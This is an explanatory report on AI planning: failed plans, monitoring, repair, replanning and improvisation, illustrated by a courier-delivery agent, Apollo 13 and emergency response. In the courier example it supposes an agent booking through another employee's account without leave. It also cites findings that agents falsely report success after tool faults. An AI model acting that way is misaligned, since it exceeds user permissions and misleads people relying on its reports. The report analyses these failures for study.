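# Improvisation by AI systems when plans fail, and mixed-initiative planning with humans

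## Plans, how they fail, and who carries them out

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with finding actions that lead from the current situation to a goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) dates the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. The robot, Shakey, moved between places, pushed objects, and used them to block and unblock doors. Its planning program, STRIPS, followed in 1971, and researchers still use its way of describing actions. Programs built on large language models now also make plans and carry them out for people, in tasks such as filing expenses and writing software.

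Both kinds of plan go wrong in ways nobody foresaw. This raises the questions of whether the machine can work out a solution that nobody gave it and whether it may act on that solution without asking.

### The parts of a planning problem

A planning problem consists of states, actions, a starting state and a goal. A state is a set of facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a set of facts that should hold at the end.

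Aiello and Georgievski use the example of a person in a locked home who wants to be outside with the keys. Three facts matter: whether the person is inside, whether the person has the keys, and whether the door is locked. Each can be true or false, so there are eight states. The action "unlock" has two preconditions, a locked door and keys in hand, and its effect is that the door is no longer locked. In symbols, an action *a* is applicable in a state *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and performing it produces the state

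*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

where add(*a*) holds the facts that the action makes true and del(*a*) those that it makes false. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each one is applicable in the state that the previous one left, and after which every fact in the goal holds. Here the plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave. The order matters, because "unlock" is not applicable until the person has the keys.

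An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions to complete a task rather than only answering questions, needs to represent all this. Its domain model contains the possible states of its situation, the actions it knows, and what each action requires and changes. One can reuse the same model for many problems by changing only the starting state or the goal. The model also limits what any plan can contain. If the lock jams, a person on the ground floor would climb out of a window, but a planner with this model cannot find that plan because none of the model's eight states involves a window.

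### Classical planners and language-model agents

A classical planner searches an explicit model of this kind. In the simplest version, it begins at the starting state, lists the applicable actions, picks one, computes the resulting state, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. If it gets stuck, it must try other choices. The search can be enormous: Aiello and Georgievski calculate that a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations has 45 million possible instances of the "load" action alone. The user gets two guarantees from this search. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. So when a complete planner reports that there is no plan, there is none in the model, though there may still be one in the world.

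A language-model agent works differently. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent writes its plan in words and calls software tools to carry it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such agents as general-purpose AI models that extra software, known as scaffolding, connects to tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and changes course where necessary, repeating this until it has finished or has to ask a person. The agent's domain model lies partly in what the language model learned in training and partly in the text it is currently working from, such as the user's instructions, the tool descriptions and the results so far, so nobody can read it in a file. This domain model does cover windows,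 but it comes with no guarantee of soundness or completeness.

Language models and classical planners no longer differ mainly in skill. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in the style of the international planning competition and checked every answer with a validation program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best classical planner 234, and the much older GPT-3.5 none. When the researchers replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, so it was not relying only on familiar words. But each task came with a complete and correct formal description, and every action worked as described, so the study tested only how well the systems make plans and doesn't show what happens when a plan fails.

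*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models, and models that reasoned at greater length, were better at judging whether a single action is applicable and what it changes. They were hardly better at judging whether a state can be reached at all, which an agent must do once its plan has failed. The strongest current systems are far larger and may not share this weakness.

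### Three assumptions that fail in practice

Most planning research has rested on simplifying assumptions. Tate (2014), in *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*, called three of them unrealistic: the agent knows everything, action descriptions capture every condition and effect, and the world changes only through the plan.

*Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 1997) shows how a plan can fail when the planner's model is incomplete. A planner flew a simulated aircraft around an airfield. In one run, the model did not include the possibility that the landing gear could go up on its own, so the planner prepared nothing for that case. The gear went up on the final approach and the aircraft crashed on the runway. In another run, the model had the same gap, but the planner had also built a test for states one step away from disaster. The test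 detected the raised gear, the aircraft flew a second circuit, the gear came down, and the aircraft landed. Atkins and colleagues built the test on the premise that a planner does not automatically detect when it has left its plan and must set resources aside to find out. Checking, while a plan runs, that its remaining steps will still work is called execution monitoring. The test worked because the model represented the position of the gear and included the fact that landing with the gear up means a crash. The method could not detect problems involving something the model did not represent at all.

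When a language-model agent plans, it assumes that its tools work as described. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server is a small program that offers tools and lists each one with a name, an input format and a description in words. The language model chooses tools by their descriptions and cannot inspect their code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 of these descriptions with the code behind them and found that 9.93 percent did not match. The checker relies on a language model, so the second decimal place means little. A typical mismatch would be a tool that is described as searching local and cloud files but searches only the local ones.

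Other tools do not run at all. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the public registry and tried to connect to each one once. The first exchange succeeded for 195 servers, 53 required credentials, and 150 failed to start, though a few might have worked on a second attempt. Two thirds of 24 hand-picked servers worked, so judging by popular tools will overestimate how many servers in the registry work.

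Classical planners assume that nothing outside the plan will change the world. *Planning for Contingencies* (1996) gives the example of assuming that nobody else will use the car and empty its tank. In *STT-Arena*, Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to buy the cheapest flight, but prices change while it is working, so the ticket it chose is no longer the right one. They built 227 test tasks around changes like this because many earlier tests of tool use took place in a world that didn't change.

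Planners keep these assumptions because they simplify planning. *Planning for Contingencies* argues that relying on them can be worthwhile where little is uncertain or recovering from a failure is easy, but is a serious mistake where recovery is difficult. Planners also can't prepare for everything. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, in their 2025 textbook on acting and planning, give the example of someone fetching a book from a high shelf. A person may be standing in the way, the stool may be gone, and the list of things that could interfere has no obvious end. They write that designers should expect plans to fail in open and changing surroundings, and should build in replanning from the start.

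A plan fails when its remaining steps can no longer be carried out or would no longer reach the goal. Ghallab and colleagues give a simple procedure for running a plan: observe the current state, report failure if the next action's preconditions do not hold, otherwise perform the action, and repeat. This procedure detects an impossible step only when that step is next. It does not detect a plan whose steps are all still possible but would no longer reach the goal, such as buying a chosen ticket that is no longer the cheapest when the goal is to buy the cheapest one. To detect this kind of failure, the agent must also compare the current state with the goal.

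### The courier example

Suppose that an agent must get a signed document to an office across town by 5 pm. It has a list of couriers, each with a booking tool, and it can read the user's calendar and send messages. Its plan is to book the first courier for three o'clock, tell the user to have the document ready, and check the delivery receipt. At two o'clock the courier's booking tool returns an error. The agent now has several options:

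- It can send the same request again, which is a retry.
- It can book another courier from its list. This is replanning: making a new plan from the present state with the actions it already knows.
- It can think of a colleague of the user's who is travelling to that office this afternoon anyway, and who could take the document along. This is improvisation, since nobody prepared the solution and it was not among the options the agent represented.
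- It can book through another employee's courier account without that person's leave. This is an unauthorized act, because it falls outside the authorization scope, the set of actions that the user has permitted for the task.
- It can ask the user what to do, which is a request for a decision.

Retrying a failed request is the right choice if the fault was temporary. But the first request may have gone through, with only the confirmation lost, and then a retry sends a second courier. MCP lets the maker of a tool mark it as safe to repeat. Of the 2,766 tools that Afsar could examine, 58.8 percent carried none of the optional safety markings, including this one. If the fault is permanent, retrying only wastes time. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a set of tests in which agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2 percent of trials.

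Replanning is safer because someone listed the other couriers for this purpose. If the agent swaps the courier and keeps the other steps as they are, this is also a plan repair, which changes part of a failed plan and keeps the rest. Test designers tend to look for replanning. *Same Error, Different Recovery* describes one benchmark that allows three responses to a broken tool: retry, switch to an equivalent tool, or recognize that no path remains. An agent that thought of the colleague would have found a response outside these three.

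The agent may also never notice the error, which is worse than any of the five options. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents recovered correctly from tool faults in only 19 to 68 percent of cases, and that 6 to 26 percent of runs with a fault ended in a confident invented answer, usually because the agent had accepted bad data when it first received it. In the courier case, the agent would tell the user that a driver was on the way, and the user would learn from the office after five that this was false.

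Neither the colleague nor the borrowed account is on the list, and an agent that can come up with the first can probably come up with the second. They differ in what the user and other people have allowed, but a domain model that records only what each action needs and changes doesn't include those permissions.

When a plan fails and the agent could invent another, it is least clear who should decide what to do. It was clear enough until two o'clock. Anthropic, for instance, offers a mode in which the user reads, edits and approves the agent's whole plan before anything happens. But a user who approved sending the document by courier has not approved giving it to a colleague. Neither the agent nor the user is well placed to decide alone. The agent can see in the calendar that the colleague is travelling, but not whether the document is confidential or whether the user would mind owing the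 colleague a favour. The user knows those things but doesn't know that the booking has failed. Anthropic distinguishes gaps in a plan that an agent can close by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle, and the colleague's trip raises one of each.

Tate thought that realistic planning systems would have to be mixed-initiative, with people and machines both able to propose, change and decide parts of a plan. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve each action in a long chain, so human decisions should come at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. This can work for planned actions. But nobody had an improvised action in mind when defining those points, so a rule will cover it only if it is broad enough, such as "ask before giving a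 document to anyone but a courier". Asking also takes time, and here there are three hours at most. If the user is in a meeting until half past four, an agent that waits for an answer may miss the colleague, who leaves at three.

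## What it means to improvise

In the courier example, only the agent that thinks of the travelling colleague improvises; the other books the next courier on its list. These two are easy to tell apart, but harder cases need conditions that one can check. Researchers who study organizations, emergencies and automated planning have each supplied part of a definition.

### Definitions from three fields

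Moorman and Miner (1998), in *Organizational improvisation and organizational memory*, defined improvisation as the degree to which composing an action and executing it converge in time. A company that writes a launch plan in March and follows it in June hardly improvises, while a team that decides each step just as it acts improvises a great deal. The definition leaves open whether the result is any good, which Moorman and Miner thought depended on the skills and facts the organization remembers. Timing alone is too broad a criterion, because it includes two neighbours chatting over a fence, who compose and speak their sentences at the same moment but have no problem to solve.

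In *Decision support for improvisation during emergency response operations*, Mendonça, Beroggi and Wallace (2001) say that responders improvise when they rework what they know in a novel way, in time to meet the situation. In their example, a deputy fire chief had to keep a fire at a chemical plant from spreading from one unit to the next during a freezing blizzard. A crane broke down, and the chief commissioned two others. Then the water ran out, and the hoses had frozen so hard that moving them would have damaged them. The team set up again at a nearby hydrant, and the chief sent for a forestry truck to carry the frozen hoses away. Mendonça and colleagues class the use of the truck as improvisation because removing an obstruction was a familiar task but using a forestry truck for it was new. The response to the crane breakdown looks more like replanning, since it only replaced one crane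 with others.

In *A cognitive model of improvisation in emergency management*, Mendonça and Wallace (2007) drew on studies of jazz to build a theory of how people improvise in emergencies, and wrote it as a computer program. They argue that emergencies require people to develop and deploy new procedures almost simultaneously, because the problem is new and there is little time. The timing matches Moorman and Miner's account, but here the problem is also urgent.

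*Cognitive-level Support for Improvisation in Emergency Response* (Mendonça, Hu and Gu, 2007) divides improvisation into two stages. Responders first recognize that no planned procedure applies, or that the right one cannot be executed, and then they assemble another. The result may be a substitution, such as carrying the injured in a school bus, or a new procedure, such as using fire trucks as showers after a chemical exposure. The paper's program takes a course of action and its goal, and returns a different course of action for the same goal. If a pumper truck is busy, the program looks for the most similar resource by type, location and the service that controls it, but only within the same group (vehicles, boats, equipment or personnel). A program like this could replace an ambulance with a bus, which this report counts as repairing a plan from a list, but it could not discover a new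 procedure such as using a fire truck as a shower. A person still decides when to leave the plan.

According to *An Architecture for Analogy-based plan improvisation* (Vattam, 2003), replanning assumes that the planner's knowledge base already contains the knowledge needed for the new plan. The thesis is about what to do when it does not. The main example is a woman cleaning mineral deposits off a kitchen faucet. When household cleaner does nothing, she remembers a friend cleaning a chrome car bumper with vinegar and tries that, with some success. She then decides to scrape the deposits off, finds that she has no sandpaper, and remembers the pumice stone she uses on her knees and elbows, which works.

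Vattam turned the pattern into a procedure:

1. A plan fails in some situation.
2. The planner searches its memory for a situation that resembles this one.
3. It carries over what worked there and formulates a new action from it.
4. It repairs the plan with the new action and tries it.
5. If the repair works, it stores the result for next time.

The program, CREAP, operates in a simulated fairy tale with a queen, a dragon and a sword. It can formulate an action when it finds no plan, when an action's precondition does not hold, or when an action lacks its expected effect. It needs to find a suitable analogue, and Vattam wrote its initial memories by hand, so its success depends partly on Vattam's choices. Vattam also grants that people may improvise in ways other than by analogy, so a definition of improvisation should not require this procedure.

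### Four conditions

Put together, these accounts give four conditions for improvisation:

- Nobody foresaw the problem and provided for it.
- Nobody prepared the solution, and the agent did not already represent it.
- The agent works the solution out while acting.
- The solution serves the goal, or the purpose behind the goal.

An agent "represents" a solution if its domain model contains the actions and effects that make up the solution, even if the agent has never combined them. Without this rule, every new plan would count as an improvisation, including a chess program's next move. An improvised solution therefore contains at least one thing that the model lacked, such as an action, a state, or an effect of a familiar action. The courier agent could already read calendars and send messages, but its model lacked the fact that a colleague on a trip can deliver a document.

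"While acting" means the plan is already under way and the time for a solution is running out. By Moorman and Miner's measure, someone who designs a repair with the tools in hand improvises more than someone who spends a day designing it and an hour building it.

A solution "serves the goal" if it is aimed at the goal's purpose, whether or not it succeeds. Using vinegar was an improvisation even though it left some of the deposit behind. The purpose matters because the goal as stated may be out of reach. If the stated goal was to deliver the paper to the office across town, but the office only needs to see the signature, a scanned copy might do. The agent could be wrong about the purpose, in which case its solution doesn't help anyone.

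*The Conversation* article *If our plan fails, can we improvise?* gives the sinking of the cruise ship Costa Concordia as an extreme example of bad improvisation. The captain ordered the ship to sail close to an Italian island as a "salute", and it hit a rock. Under the four conditions, however, the salute was not improvisation, because there was no problem for it to solve.

Permission is not among the conditions, so borrowing another employee's courier account can be improvisation too.

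### The Apollo 13 air filter

A famous improvised repair is the air filter that kept the crew of Apollo 13 alive in April 1970. An oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon, and the three astronauts had to shut down their command module to save its power for re-entry and move into the lunar module. The lunar module's air system had two canisters of lithium hydroxide, which absorbs carbon dioxide (Dür and Jones, 2012, *Building an Apollo 13 LiOH Canister Adapter*). Together these could support two people for about 30 hours. The crew needed enough for three people for at least four days, nearly five times as much. The spare lunar canisters were out of reach. The command module had plenty of canisters, but they were square and did not fit.

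Engineers in Houston worked out the solution. Ed Smylie, who headed NASA's crew systems division, saw the problem about four hours after the explosion. Pearlman (2025), in *NASA engineer Ed Smylie, who led carbon dioxide fix on Apollo 13*, reports that Smylie first thought of running the command module's own scrubbers and piping the clean air across, but that would have needed the power the crew was saving. The engineers then went through the list of everything stored on board and, as Smylie recalls in Mississippi State University's *MSU remembers legacy of Apollo 13 legend, alumnus Ed Smylie* (2025), found duct tape on it. They had canisters flown in by chartered aeroplane and tested the design that same day. About 60 people took part. The engineers changed the design after testing. According to Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues (2020), in *Day 4, part 4*, they discovered that tape barely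 stuck to the canister's Teflon coating, so their procedure began with winding two belts of tape around it, sticky side out, for the other materials to stick to.

The crew built the first adapter about a day and a half after the explosion. Joe Kerwin, the astronaut who spoke to them from Mission Control, read out the steps one at a time, and Swigert repeated each one and carried it out. They made an arch out of a cardboard cue card to keep the airflow from sucking the plastic against the canister, pulled a plastic bag over the top, pushed a spacesuit hose into a corner of the bag, and taped it all up. This took about 45 minutes.

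The transcript also shows what the instructions left out. Kerwin forgot to say which way one set of tapes should face, and Swigert asked. Kerwin had not listed anything to plug a hole in the bottom of the canister, so he suggested a wet wipe, a piece of sock or crumpled tape, and the crew cut up a towel instead. Swigert trimmed the cue card to fit. At the end he reported that the arch was too small for the hose to point downwards, so its opening lay sideways. He thought it would still work, and Kerwin agreed. A few hours later NASA announced that carbon dioxide in the lunar module was down to 0.1 millimetres of mercury. It had been 4.7 when the crew finished the first adapter.

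People on the ground devised nearly all of the solution and the crew carried it out, though popular retellings often credit the astronauts with the idea, as *If our plan fails, can we improvise?* does. NASA's *Interior view of “mail box” for purging carbon dioxide from Lunar Module* confirms that engineers designed and tested the device before suggesting it to the crew. The crew itself improvised only the small adjustments, but if one counts the crew and Mission Control as one team, that team worked out the filter during the flight, while the air was getting worse. Whether the filter was improvised therefore depends partly on whom one counts as the agent, and the same will be true when a person and a machine share a plan.

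Someone may have worked out the solution before Apollo 13 flew. Ken Mattingly, an astronaut who lost his seat on the flight after exposure to German measles, helped on the ground. In Popular Science's *An Insider Account Of The Hack That Saved Apollo 13*, he recalls training for an earlier mission, when one exercise simulated contaminated air in the command module and the crew had to move to the lunar module. The trainees taped a plastic bag around a canister and attached it to a suit hose. Everyone had thought the exercise far-fetched, but after the explosion somebody remembered it, and the team did the same thing. Smylie doesn't mention the exercise in his account, and both men were speaking decades later.

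If Mattingly's memory is right, the central trick had been rehearsed and only had to be adapted to a different emergency, to whatever was on board, and to a crew who could not see the prototype. That is still improvisation, and it follows Vattam's pattern closely, including the remark that reminded the others of the old exercise. But it took much less improvisation than inventing a filter from nothing. Other parts of the rescue were prepared more fully. NASA's mission report lists several procedures that planners had thought out before launch, including how to run the lunar module with minimum cooling.

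### Stored plans, new routes, lucky tries and jazz

Using a stored contingency plan is not improvisation, even in an emergency. A pilot who follows the checklist for an engine failure is using a solution that other people worked out earlier. But preparation and improvisation are compatible. Mendonça, Beroggi and Wallace quote the sociologist Gary Kreps, who held that even modest preparation makes people better at improvising, and the Apollo exercise supports this. Emergency managers have nonetheless been uneasy about improvisation because it seems to reveal a failure to plan. *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management* counters this view with Kathleen Tierney's argument that an event that requires no improvisation is probably not a disaster.

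A navigation app that finds a new route around a closed road is replanning, though it meets some of the conditions for improvisation. The driver did not expect the closure, no one had stored that route, and the app computes it during the trip. But the app's makers expected closures, and every road on the new route was already on its map, with its length and direction. Finding that a driver can cut through a supermarket car park that the map shows as a blank would be closer to improvisation.

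Suppose instead that an agent randomly changes the details of a failed request until one version succeeds. Nobody foresaw the fault or listed that version in advance, and it serves the goal. But the agent didn't work out the solution, because it had no more reason to expect success from that version than from the others. Vattam similarly distinguishes improvising from experiments that run through combinations of actions, because an improviser has some basis for the attempt. The agent can still use what it found by luck. If it notices which detail made the difference and changes that detail on purpose when the fault returns, the second attempt has a basis that the first lacked.

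A jazz solo is the purest case of improvisation under Moorman and Miner's definition, since the musician composes and plays the notes at the same time. It doesn't count in this report, because the solo is part of the programme and no plan has broken down. A saxophonist who finishes the tune after a key jams, using fingerings never tried before, improvises in both senses. The musical sense is older and more familiar, but this report uses a narrower one because it is about failed plans, where an agent must also keep to a goal that somebody else set.

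### Suchman's argument and the replies to it

The conditions above assume that people and machines usually follow plans and sometimes have to depart from them. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist then working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, attacked that assumption in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). The argument runs as follows:

1. A plan is a description of actions, and every description leaves details out.
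2. People act in particular circumstances, which they cannot fully know in advance and which change as they act.
3. What a person does at each moment depends on those circumstances, including ones that the plan left out.
4. So the plan does not determine what the person does.

Suchman concluded that a plan is a resource for action. Someone about to run rapids in a canoe may decide beforehand to keep left and pass between two rocks. Once in the water, the canoeist responds to the current with trained skill. The plan is useful because it puts the canoe in a good starting position. Suchman also watched people use a photocopier whose help system used a stored plan to interpret their actions. The machine could detect little more than button presses and the opening of covers. When a mistake happened to produce the expected signal, the machine went on to the next instruction without detecting the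 mistake.

The Apollo transcript supports the third premise. Kerwin's procedure was as careful as engineers could make it, and Swigert still had to ask about the tape and trim the card. But the conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a plan that doesn't specify every movement can still rule out most of them. Without Houston's procedure, the crew very probably wouldn't have started by winding tape inside out.

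In artificial intelligence, Philip Agre and David Chapman took a similar view further. Their program, described in *Pengi* (1987), played a video game in which a penguin is chased by bees through a maze of ice blocks and kicks blocks at them. Pengi made no plans and kept no complete model of the maze. A network of simple circuits chose each move from what the program could perceive at that moment. It represented things by their role in the game, such as "the bee that is chasing me", rather than by giving each bee a name and a position. Agre and Chapman thought that people improvise much of their everyday activity in this way, and that they use plans more as advice to interpret than as programs to run.

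Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in *Situated Action* (1993) that situated action is part of symbolic artificial intelligence rather than an alternative to it. They defined a symbol as a pattern that stands for something and that a system can use to process information. By this definition, Pengi uses symbols, because its marker for the chasing bee stands for that bee. They also argued that the traditional approach doesn't require a plan to settle every movement beforehand, since a symbolic system can look at the world and choose its next step based on what it finds.

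If "symbol" is defined that broadly, they have a strong case about Pengi. Their argument is a weaker answer to Suchman, who claimed that plans leave things out, whatever they are made of. Neither side gives a reason to call Pengi's play improvisation in the sense used here. Pengi chose its actions as late as possible, but its designers knew about the bees and built in the responses.

If every action departs from its plan in some detail, as Suchman argues, then every action is improvised and the definition distinguishes nothing. Vattam avoids this problem by describing the plan at a fixed level of detail. Someone whose plan is to go to the garage, get in the car and drive to work does not improvise by braking for a cyclist, because the plan hasn't changed. If the car dies in the middle of the road, the plan has to change. Whether an agent improvised therefore depends on the level of detail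 at which the plan is described. Swigert's towel counts as improvisation against Kerwin's list of materials, but not against a plan described only as "plug the hole".

### Whether a machine can improvise at all

An older doubt concerns machines in general. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything. Applied to planning, the objection has these steps:

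1. A machine's program and inputs fix the set of solutions that it can produce.
2. Whatever solution it finds was therefore in that set before the plan failed.
3. To pick something out of an existing set is not to make something new.
4. Improvising requires making something new.

If all four hold, no machine improvises. It only searches.

The third step is the weak one. A pianist picks notes from 88 keys, and the engineers in Houston picked their materials from a storage list. Every adapter they could have built was already in the set of possible combinations of those materials. If choosing from an existing set rules out novelty, the Apollo adapter wasn't novel either.

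Improvisation is better judged by what the agent represented when its plan failed. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Gizzi, Nair and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the concepts an agent has, meaning the states and actions it knows, from all the concepts it could possibly have. In the paper's example, a robot must leave a small room with the lights off. The room contains a box and a switch, and the lights stay off only while something holds the switch down. The robot knows how to move and how to push the box to an empty place. It can't reach the goal with those two actions, so an ordinary planner would report failure. If the robot discovers that it can push the box onto the switch, it gains an action that was always physically possible but new to it, and it can then reach the goal. Other researchers call such a case a MacGyver problem, after a television hero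 who builds tools from whatever is at hand.

A defender of the objection can correctly answer that programmers wrote the procedure that led the robot to the new action, so the discovery was in the set after all. But if a person's brain also follows physical laws, the same can be said of Smylie. The objection then no longer separates machines from people, because it is about whether anything that obeys laws can originate anything.

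When novelty is defined relative to the agent, one agent can improvise a solution that another looks up. If the courier agent's instructions had said "or ask a colleague who is going there", asking the colleague would have been one more option on its list. To show that an agent improvised, researchers therefore need to know what it represented beforehand. For the robot, this means reading two actions and a grid of nine squares. It is much harder for a language model, which is one reason researchers have found it difficult to establish whether current models improvise.

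### Control improvisation

Computer scientists also use "improvisation" for a formal problem that has little to do with failed plans. *Control Improvisation* (Fremont, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) addresses how to generate random sequences that obey strict rules and usually stay close to a model. The idea came from programs that play variations on a jazz melody. It also applies to a patrolling robot, which must avoid obstacles and keep roughly to its route but should not be too predictable.

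The user supplies a hard specification, a soft specification and limits on length. The set *I* contains every sequence of permitted length that satisfies the hard specification, and Fremont and colleagues call its members improvisations. The subset *A* contains those that also satisfy the soft one. An improviser is a program that draws a sequence *w* at random, with probability *D*(*w*), so that

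- Pr(*w* ∈ *I*) = 1, the hard constraint;
- Pr(*w* ∈ *A*) ≥ 1 − *ε*, the soft constraint, where *ε* is the share of exceptions allowed;
- *λ* ≤ *D*(*w*) ≤ *ρ* for every *w* in *I*, the randomness requirement.

In their small example, a program must generate variations on the string 001. The hard rule is that a string has three digits and no two 1s in a row, which leaves 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101 (the set *I*). The soft rule is that it differs from 001 in at most one digit, which leaves 000, 001 and 101 (the set *A*). Suppose each string may make up at most a quarter of the output (*ρ* = 1/4), with no minimum (*λ* = 0) and no exceptions to the soft rule (*ε* = 0). Then no improviser exists, because three strings at a quarter each add up to only three quarters. If exceptions may make up a quarter of the output (*ε* = 1/4), the program can draw evenly from 000, 001, 101 and 100. In general,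 with *λ* = 0, an improviser exists exactly when *I* has at least 1/*ρ* members and *A* has at least (1 − *ε*)/*ρ*. With *ε* = 1/4, those minimums are four and three, and the sets have five and three members.

This differs from improvising after a plan fails, because nothing needs to have gone wrong. The specifications settle which sequences are acceptable before the program runs, so it cannot produce one that its user has not already allowed. A later version, in *Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018), looks more similar because the system takes turns with an adversary. But a solution there is a strategy that satisfies the constraints against every possible adversary, so it already has a response to each move that the problem allows. The patrolling robot also needs randomness so that an intruder cannot guess its route, whereas the courier agent gains nothing from randomness because it needs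 only one way to get the document across town by five.

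## Repairing a plan or making a new one from known options

The courier agent that books the next courier on its list doesn't improvise, but it can still go wrong in several places. Recovery from known options goes as follows:

1. Notice that the plan has failed.
2. Find out which of the remaining steps the failure breaks.
3. Retry the failed step, if the fault may be temporary.
4. Repair the plan, if some of its steps still work.
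5. Replan, if no repair works.
6. Stop and report the failure, if the known actions give no working plan.

When researchers broke the tools of language-model agents on purpose, the agents did worst at noticing hidden failures and at stopping.

### Checking what the rest of the plan needs

Checking only the next action's preconditions can miss a failure, as the example of the cheapest ticket showed. A better monitor has a list for each point in the plan of everything that must be true for the rest of the plan to work. A planner can compute these lists by working backwards from the goal.

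Take the last action first. Every fact in the goal must already hold before that action, unless the action itself makes the fact true, and the action's own preconditions must hold as well. The planner then treats this list as the goal for the action before, and continues to the start of the plan. If *R*ᵢ stands for the requirements just after action *a*ᵢ, and the last of these lists is the goal itself, the rule is

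*R*ᵢ₋₁ = (*R*ᵢ \ add(*a*ᵢ)) ∪ pre(*a*ᵢ),

which applies as long as *a*ᵢ makes none of the facts in *R*ᵢ false. For the person in the locked home who wants to be outside with the keys, it gives these lists:

| Point in the plan | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Before getting the keys | inside, door locked |
| Before unlocking the door | inside, door locked, keys in hand |
| Before leaving | inside, door unlocked, keys in hand |
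| At the end | outside, keys in hand |

Suppose the person unlocks the door and then drops the keys behind a radiator. Walking through an unlocked door doesn't require keys, so a check of the next action's preconditions finds nothing wrong. The fuller list includes the keys because the goal requires them, so the monitor detects the loss while the person is still inside. The lists can also save work. If the person picks up the keys and finds the door already unlocked, every condition on the list for leaving is true, and the person can skip unlocking it.

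By 1972, the robot Shakey's software had a monitor called PLANEX. When the robot could not just repeat a step, PLANEX sent the changed state back to the planner, which returned actions leading to a point where the robot could resume the original plan.

The lists also help to show which other steps a failure affects. In the courier plan, checking the receipt depends on a driver having come, but telling the user to have the document ready does not, so that message can stay in the plan. A language-model agent has no formal list of effects to calculate with, but it can write down what must remain true and use its tools to check.

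Checking takes time, so Atkins and Durfee, whose planner flew the simulated aircraft with the faulty landing gear, had to decide which unexpected states were worth a test. They chose three kinds:

- dead ends, where the planner has an action that keeps the aircraft safe but no route to the goal;
- removed states, which the planner knew about but dropped as unlikely because it could not fit every response into the time available;
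- states of imminent failure, which the planner thought unreachable but which are one step from disaster.

In seven simulated flights, the gear went up on the final approach. Both flights without the tests crashed. In one of them the planner had foreseen the raised gear, but its only response was to hold altitude, so the aircraft flew straight ahead until it ran out of fuel. With the tests, the aircraft landed in all three flights where the planner had a command for lowering the gear. In the other two flights, the tests detected the failure, but the planner had no such command and could only circle. The gear locked into place by itself in one of these flights, and the aircraft ran out of fuel in the other.

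The planner did not build these tests for states that it classified as unreachable and that were not immediately dangerous. An aircraft in such a state might drift back into its plan, or might remain safe forever without reaching its goal. No test could detect a state that differs from an expected one only in a fact missing from the model, because tests compare only the values of known facts. If the courier agent's model doesn't include the receiving office's opening hours, and the office closes early for a fire drill, every check will pass until the driver finds the door locked.

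### The cost of repair

Once the agent knows which steps are broken, it can repair the plan and reuse most of the earlier work, but Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that repair isn't guaranteed to be faster than replanning. Repair cannot be easier than planning in general, because the old plan might have no steps, and the repair program would then have to do all the planning itself. Both problems are PSPACE-complete in the general case, so no known method is fast every time.

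Repairing a plan can even be harder than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler define a repair as a working plan that keeps at least a given number of the old steps. For some restricted kinds of problem, a program can always find a new plan quickly, but finding one that keeps enough old steps is NP-complete, so again no known method is always fast. This is true even when the new goal differs from the old one in a single fact. Repair is harder because the program must search the working plans for one that keeps enough old steps, whereas a program that replans can accept the first plan that works.

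These results are about the worst case, and repair has done better in practice. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, built a repair program on top of an existing planner and compared it with replanning from scratch. The repaired plans were closer to the original ones, and the program could find them faster. Saetti and Scala (2025), in *Optimally stable plan repair*, looked for the repair that changes the original plan least. They turned each repair problem into an ordinary planning problem in which reusing an old step adds no penalty, while adding a new step or dropping an old one adds a penalty of 1. The plan with the lowest total penalty is then the one closest to the original. On problems from the 2018 planning competition, this was more effective than replanning in many cases. Repair is therefore often worth trying first, but an agent with a deadline needs to be able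 to give up on it and replan.

### Plan stability

A planner may keep an old plan for stability as well as speed. Fox and colleagues argue that stability, meaning the similarity of the new plan to the old one, is valuable in itself. Saetti and Scala's reason is that people who have already checked a plan have to check every change to it. Other agents may also depend on the plan. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) gives the examples of warehouses and military operations, where one agent's action can break another's plan, so a large change by one agent may force the others to change their plans too.

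To measure stability, Fox and colleagues count the actions removed from the old plan and the actions added in the new one. For an old plan π and a new plan π′, the distance is

*D*(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|.

A distance of zero means that both plans contain the same actions. Repeated actions count separately, and order doesn't matter.

Suppose that the courier agent had a longer plan, that courier A accepted the booking, and that it cancelled at two o'clock after the agent had sent all its messages. The plan was:

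1. Book courier A for three o'clock.
2. Tell the user to have the document ready by three.
3. Ask reception to give the document to the driver.
4. Tell the receiving office to expect a courier.
5. Check the delivery receipt.

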